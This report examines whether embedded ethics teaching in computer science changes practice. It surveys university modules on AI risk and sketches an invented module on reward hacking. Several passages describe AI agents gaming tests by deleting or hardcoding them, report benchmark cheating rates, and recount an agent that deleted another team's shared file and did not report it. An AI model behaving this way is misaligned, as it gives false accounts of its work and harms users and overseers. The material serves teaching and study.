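McNamara and colleagues tested whether a written code of ethics changes what developers decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short workplace dilemmas, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the other half that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, giving them a summary and a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

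One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case. According to the published counts, 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write software to evade a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals had said that ethical behavior was probably or definitely important for success in an organization, so at least 37 must have said this and still been willing to write the software.

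The experiment is a weak test of embedded ethics, because reading a code of ethics takes a few minutes and involves no discussion or practice. Both groups also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the comparison measures only what the code added to that message. The researchers could have missed a modest effect because the groups were so small.

A more encouraging side result is that none of the 19 students who recalled the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this does not show that knowing the case changed their answer. But it gives instructors a reason to try real cases with known consequences, which students may remember better than a list of principles.

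### What happens after someone speaks up

Some companies employ people specifically to raise ethical problems, and their experience suggests what a new graduate would face. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but they struggled to get changes made because senior managers rarely gave them the authority, staff or time.

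Launch dates caused much of the trouble, because teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model and shortly before its release, when a serious change would mean delay. Performance targets added to it, because companies judged teams on revenue or user numbers, and a fairness improvement was hard to express in those terms. One intern's job was to show that harm from a platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. His team also had three bosses in three months, and such reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics workers relied on.

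Speaking up carried a personal risk, which interviewees said was greatest for people from marginalized groups. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower and saw nothing that would protect him. A junior engineer with the same concern would usually have even less standing, and raising ethical problems would not be part of the job.

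These interviews are evidence of how good advice fails inside a company, but not of how often it does. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Engineers seem to have the least influence over how others use their work. Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2023 study by David Widder and others in which engineers' concerns were mostly about how a technology was used, which they had little say over, and less often about its design.

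A person can also understand a risk and have no power over the decision. Suppose many employees at an AI company believe its strongest model is too unsafe to release. Another lesson in noticing the danger would add little, because they already see it. The company still decides whether to release the model. If it delayed the release, the delay alone would not show that the employees' concern caused it.

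### Whether modules do harm

This is good evidence that modules are not enough, but the evidence that they do harm is much weaker.

One possible harm is the overconfidence that Raji and colleagues describe. Two surveys of students, neither of which tested modules, found mixed evidence of it. Padiyath and colleagues found slightly more faith in purely technical solutions among people who had taken an ethics course, but Princeton students who had taken a technology ethics elective were more willing than others to consult experts.

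Ethics teaching may also help companies avoid criticism and regulation. Green describes "ethics-washing", in which companies talk about ethics for that purpose. He cites a European Commission expert group on AI that had only four ethicists among its 52 members. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, said that industry representatives had weakened his work on uses of AI that should be off limits. Green also cites Google's dismissal of the two leaders of its ethical AI team after a dispute over a paper that criticized large language models. These examples concern companies and an official advisory group, not university teaching. The Challenge has ties to the industry, as three of its four original funders drew on technology fortunes. But to show that its modules cause this harm, a critic would need a case in which a company or lawmaker used university ethics teaching as a reason to avoid regulation.

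Raji and colleagues call university ethics teaching an important step. They recommend courses that departments run together, talks by people whom algorithms have harmed, and explanations from practitioners of how companies make products. Several of these ideas would fit in a module. In a session on a hiring algorithm, students could ask who in the company approved it, who could have stopped it and which regulator would hear a complaint. Discussing these questions would also answer Lattman's objection.

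### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of embedded ethics can accept most of the structural critique and still argue that teaching is necessary, though not sufficient. Requiring an ethics review does little good if nobody on the team can recognize what to send for review. The interviews by Ali and colleagues support this argument. Ethics workers had little formal power, so they depended on engineers who cared, and they sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. They also had better experiences when teams consulted them early in a design. A graduate who spots a problem early and knows whom to call could therefore make a difference without having the power to stop a launch.

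Engineers also control some important decisions. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) gives the example of a team told to find a way to keep birds off a property. Someone else has set the goal, but the team can still compare methods on ethical grounds. Machine learning engineers make a similar choice when they pick a loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts. Ryan Dougherty argues in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* that this choice brings values into a system even though it looks purely technical. An engineer who picks a loss function for a hiring tool decides what counts as a mistake, and her manager may never ask about it.

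It is still too strong to call the teaching necessary. Google engineers organized against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, in 2018, before the Challenge had made any awards. Volkswagen's engineers also objected without the Challenge's help. Green credits many improvements in technology to pressure from workers acting together and from outside activists and journalists. It is more defensible to claim that teaching makes such people more common and better prepared, but nobody has yet collected the evidence needed to support this.

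Evidence that the teaching changes practice in industry would have to come from graduates several years into their jobs, including comparable graduates who had no modules. Toronto is well placed to collect it, because its program grew from 400 students in its first year to more than 8,000 course enrollments in its fourth. Researchers could compare students who just missed the modules with those who came soon after. The questionnaire in *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) covers whether people feel able to voice ethical views and whether they believe institutions would respond. Besides these attitudes, researchers would need to ask about events, for example the last ethical concern a graduate noticed at work, whom they told, and what changed.

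Such a study could also test the defenders' reply to the structural critique. If teaching works only alongside good management, then at companies that review products early, graduates who had modules should get more problems fixed than graduates who didn't, and at other companies they should do no better. If they do no better even at companies with early review, the critics' doubts about training individuals would look much stronger. The researchers would have to promise anonymity and probably work without the employers' help. Four of the people who agreed to talk to Ali and colleagues still refused to be recorded.

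## What students are taught about AI risk

Graduates can raise only the problems they recognize, so the value of the teaching depends partly on which risks it covers. AI poses at least three kinds of risk. The first is present harm from systems in ordinary use, such as bias and loss of privacy. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women, for example, harms them even if nobody meant it to. The second is deliberate misuse, such as using AI to fake a video of a politician. The third is that a system can act against its developers' intentions, as when a coding agent rewrites the test that detects a bug instead of fixing the bug.

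These risks need different remedies. More representative data may make a hiring tool fairer, but it won't stop a fraudster, and stopping fraudsters won't keep an agent from cheating an honest user.

### What the published modules cover

Northeastern, Harvard, Stanford and Toronto all teach about present harms. Their published materials give a patchier picture of the other two kinds of risk.

| Program | Present harms | Deliberate misuse | Systems acting against developers' intentions |
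|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern | Bias in decision tools | Autonomous weapons, as an assignment option | Worst-case scenarios in the assignment |
| Harvard | Discrimination, privacy, lost jobs | Deepfakes, autonomous weapons | Value alignment, a self-driving car crash |
| Stanford | Bias, privacy, labor | Dual-use technology | Reward hacking, value alignment |
| Toronto | Bias, privacy, accessibility | Misinformation, named as a topic | AI safety, named as a topic |

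*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* describes a module in Northeastern's AI course that took two 100-minute sessions. In the first, students used the Moral Machine, an MIT website where users choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. They then discussed whether a survey of public intuition is a good guide to designing a car. In the second, small groups looked for sources of bias in facial recognition and in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child is being abused or neglected. For the assignment, each student chose an application, such as autonomous weapons or care robots, and described whom it would affect and the worst that could happen if it became widespread. What students learned about misuse or loss of control therefore depended partly on which application they chose.

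Evidence about other Challenge grantees comes mainly from the student projects that Mozilla lists. At Kirinyaga University in Kenya, students made an animation about diagnostic software that fails on darker skin. A team at Kisii University built a mental health chatbot that removes identifying details and tells users it is an AI. Most of Mozilla's project descriptions deal with privacy, bias, security or accessibility. They cover only what students built, so the courses may have taught much more.

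Harvard's early modules had a similar focus. Explore AI Ethics' *Embedded EthiCS Harvard open source repository of course modules* lists 15 as of March 2020, several on privacy or discrimination. *The Ethics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Grant, 2023) describes a module added to a robotics course that spring. Students predicted how such weapons would change a battlefield, then discussed whether leaving life-and-death decisions to machines respects human dignity. They also considered whether technologists should pledge not to work on these weapons.

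Lists of modules can miss relevant teaching. Wells (2023) reports in *Thinking Responsibly About AI Systems* that by fall 2021, Harvard's general AI course had a lecture on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right goals. The embedded module came later in the term and covered responsibility more broadly.

By 2025 Harvard was putting new emphasis on AI. The Harvard Gazette describes a module on a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The car dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, so the case shows how a sensible rule can cause harm in a situation its designers did not foresee.

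Stanford has published the clearest examples of teaching about systems that act against their developers' intentions. Stanford Embedded Ethics lists a 70-minute lecture on misuse, accidents, reward hacking and scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check). Two 45-minute lectures in the reinforcement learning course cover whether an AI agent should follow its user's intentions, preferences or best interests, or do what is morally right. These can conflict, for example when someone who wants to lose weight quickly asks a chatbot for a crash diet that may be bad for them.

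The University of Toronto has published eight modules, including ones on biased image recognition, addictive games and the objectives of recommender systems. None has a title about misuse or loss of control, but the program may still cover both, since the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* lists AI safety and misinformation among the program's topics.

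### What students asked for, and what universities added

Some Harvard students wanted more than modules. In *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, an October 2023 column in the Harvard Crimson, Wang quoted Nikola Jurkovic, who said the university was "in dire need" of classes that help steer technology in the right direction. Jurkovic thought far more effort was going into making technology powerful than into shaping it well, and he was exploring a special degree program on making AI's effects positive. Other students complained about how courses treated the existing modules. Swati Goel skipped one because its assignment was ungraded, and Conan Lu said nobody graded his essay. Students interested in policy wanted technical courses they could follow. The column is an opinion piece based on a few interviews, so it shows that some students wanted these changes but not how many.

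In spring 2024 Harvard offered its first overview course on AI for undergraduates, according to Harvard Magazine's *How is Artificial Intelligence Being Taught at Harvard?* (2024). In fall 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a graduate course there on AI safety. The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), covers all three kinds of risk, with sessions on economic effects, on military and surveillance uses, and on deception and reward hacking by AI systems.

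Deng and Rivera prepared an embedded ethics lecture on reward hacking, *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, for a general AI course at Stanford. Their slides cite a paper from February 2024, so at least this version is newer than the Crimson column. In spring 2026, Stanford offered a full course, *How to make a moral agent*, on what it would take for a machine to have values. In a lecture for that course, *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb discuss extinction and loss of control.

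Other universities have started courses too. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) is an advanced seminar on AI safety, and UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) includes hands-on homework. MIT's *C42 AI Alignment*, which combines political theory with computer science, is open to all undergraduates.

Evidence of results is scarce, and the best comes from Barak's course. In the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 35 of the 65 students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than learning. Students praised the guest speakers and research projects, but several wanted more technical lectures or problem sets, and one complained that the course took the industry's own safety work "as gospel". Barak also works at OpenAI, as the syllabus discloses, and many of the guests came from OpenAI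 or Anthropic.

The students' work is better evidence of skill. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant says students reproduced published safety experiments, changed them slightly and then did a final project. One project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) investigated how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from data that seems unrelated to them. But applicants had to reproduce a research result to get into the course, so many could already do this kind of work, and their projects don't show how much the course added.

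### An illustration: a module on reward hacking

The following module for a machine learning course is invented. Reward hacking is when a system scores well without doing its task as intended. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. Deng and Rivera use a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for points, and the agent found a way to collect them without making progress in the race.

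Students could start with a coding agent whose reward is the share of tests that its program passes. If an honest repair passes eight of ten tests, the agent earns 0.8. If it also deletes the two failing tests, it passes all the remaining ones and earns 1.0. Training then favors deleting tests, even though this doesn't improve the user's program.

One remedy that Deng and Rivera teach is constrained reinforcement learning, which adds a separate cost for unsafe behavior. Training looks for the policy π, or way of choosing actions, that solves:

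maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. If changing a test file costs 1 and d is 0, the agent may not change the test files. But it could still cheat without breaking the constraint by writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that real agents do this.

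For the case, the class could use test results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

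Students should also ask how reliable the scores are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores may be. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

The ethical question is whether a company may give an agent access to shared files when it knows the agent sometimes cheats. If Gray Swan's rates held for the company's own work, which they may not, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would cheat 8 times at the lowest rate and 628 at the highest. Even 8 could be too many if the people who bear the losses never agreed to the risk.

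For the assignment, students would train a small agent to manage simulated storage, rewarded only for the space it frees. They would record its reward and how many files in active use it deletes, then add a constraint and have a classmate look for a way around it. They would then write a one-page memo to a manager who wants to launch the agent next week, recommending what it may access, who should monitor it and who must hear about mistakes. The memo would give them practice in disagreeing with a boss, which Lattman found missing from the Harvard module he attended.

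### What the embedded format can and cannot do

A module like this links the risk to the method that produces it. Students would see a reward they wrote themselves lead to cheating, which may persuade them more than a general warning.

Teaching AI risk through modules in core courses would reach students who would never choose a course on AI safety. Barak's course drew 274 expressions of interest, and at least some of those admitted were already committed to the subject. In a post about the first class, written with Siwek and Wang, Jay Chooi mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. By contrast, Stanford's McCoy Family Center puts modules in core courses that thousands of undergraduates take each year. Departments can also add modules quickly. Harvard's Kopec told the Gazette that a university can train its teams in a week, without hiring faculty or getting a new course approved.

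Time limits how much a course can cover. Deng and Rivera fit reward hacking, constrained learning and training from human feedback into a single lecture. Northeastern's session on bias had about 15 minutes of lecturing, and the rest was group work and discussion. The storage assignment would probably need at least a week of homework, and a professor would have to cut something else to make room.

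The instructor may also lack technical depth. In Northeastern's 2021 study, one of the two module instructors had formal computer science training, while the other had worked with computing only from the ethics side. A philosopher without that training could lead a good discussion of responsibility but struggle to explain why a student's constraint failed. The course's professor could help, though Kopec told Wang that professors have little time. Stand-alone courses can have the same problem. *CS182 The Bug in Stanford's CS Department*, an opinion piece in the Stanford Review, accuses Stanford's computing ethics course of treating technical subjects with little rigor.

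Material on AI also goes out of date quickly. Toronto last changed its recommender module in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Gray Swan's rates describe models that companies will soon replace. The boat race example is from 2016 but still works in class because the mechanism it shows has not changed. Instructors could therefore keep the explanation and replace the figures each term.

### Judging a risk and reducing it

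Judging a risk means noticing who could be hurt, estimating how likely that is and deciding whether it is acceptable. Reducing it takes technical skills, such as testing a model for bias or writing a constraint that an AI agent cannot get around. A student may be good at one and not the other. For example, a student might explain clearly why an agent should not delete another team's file but write a constraint that the agent easily evades, or write an excellent constraint for a weapon that nobody should build.

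*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes a team project in a machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. Students, nearly all of them at graduate level, built a system to detect depression from speech, checked whether it leaked private information or treated groups differently, and experimented with algorithms for reducing bias.

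The 33 students who answered surveys before and after the course showed no significant change in attitudes. Their essays on ethical dilemmas became slightly deeper, with scores rising from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not test whether students had become better at reducing bias. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) has a similar gap. Students left its lessons more concerned about AI's ethical effects and more confident about discussing regulation, but neither result shows that they could make a system safer.

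Technical skill probably takes much longer to build than a module allows. Barak's students had advanced preparation, a full semester and money for computing, and some still wanted more technical practice. The head teaching assistant doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades. The University of Florida gives the subject even more time in its master's degree in AI safety, which has separate three-course certificates in the social side of technology, safe AI and governance.

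Modules are better suited to teaching many programmers to recognize a risk and try one way of reducing it.
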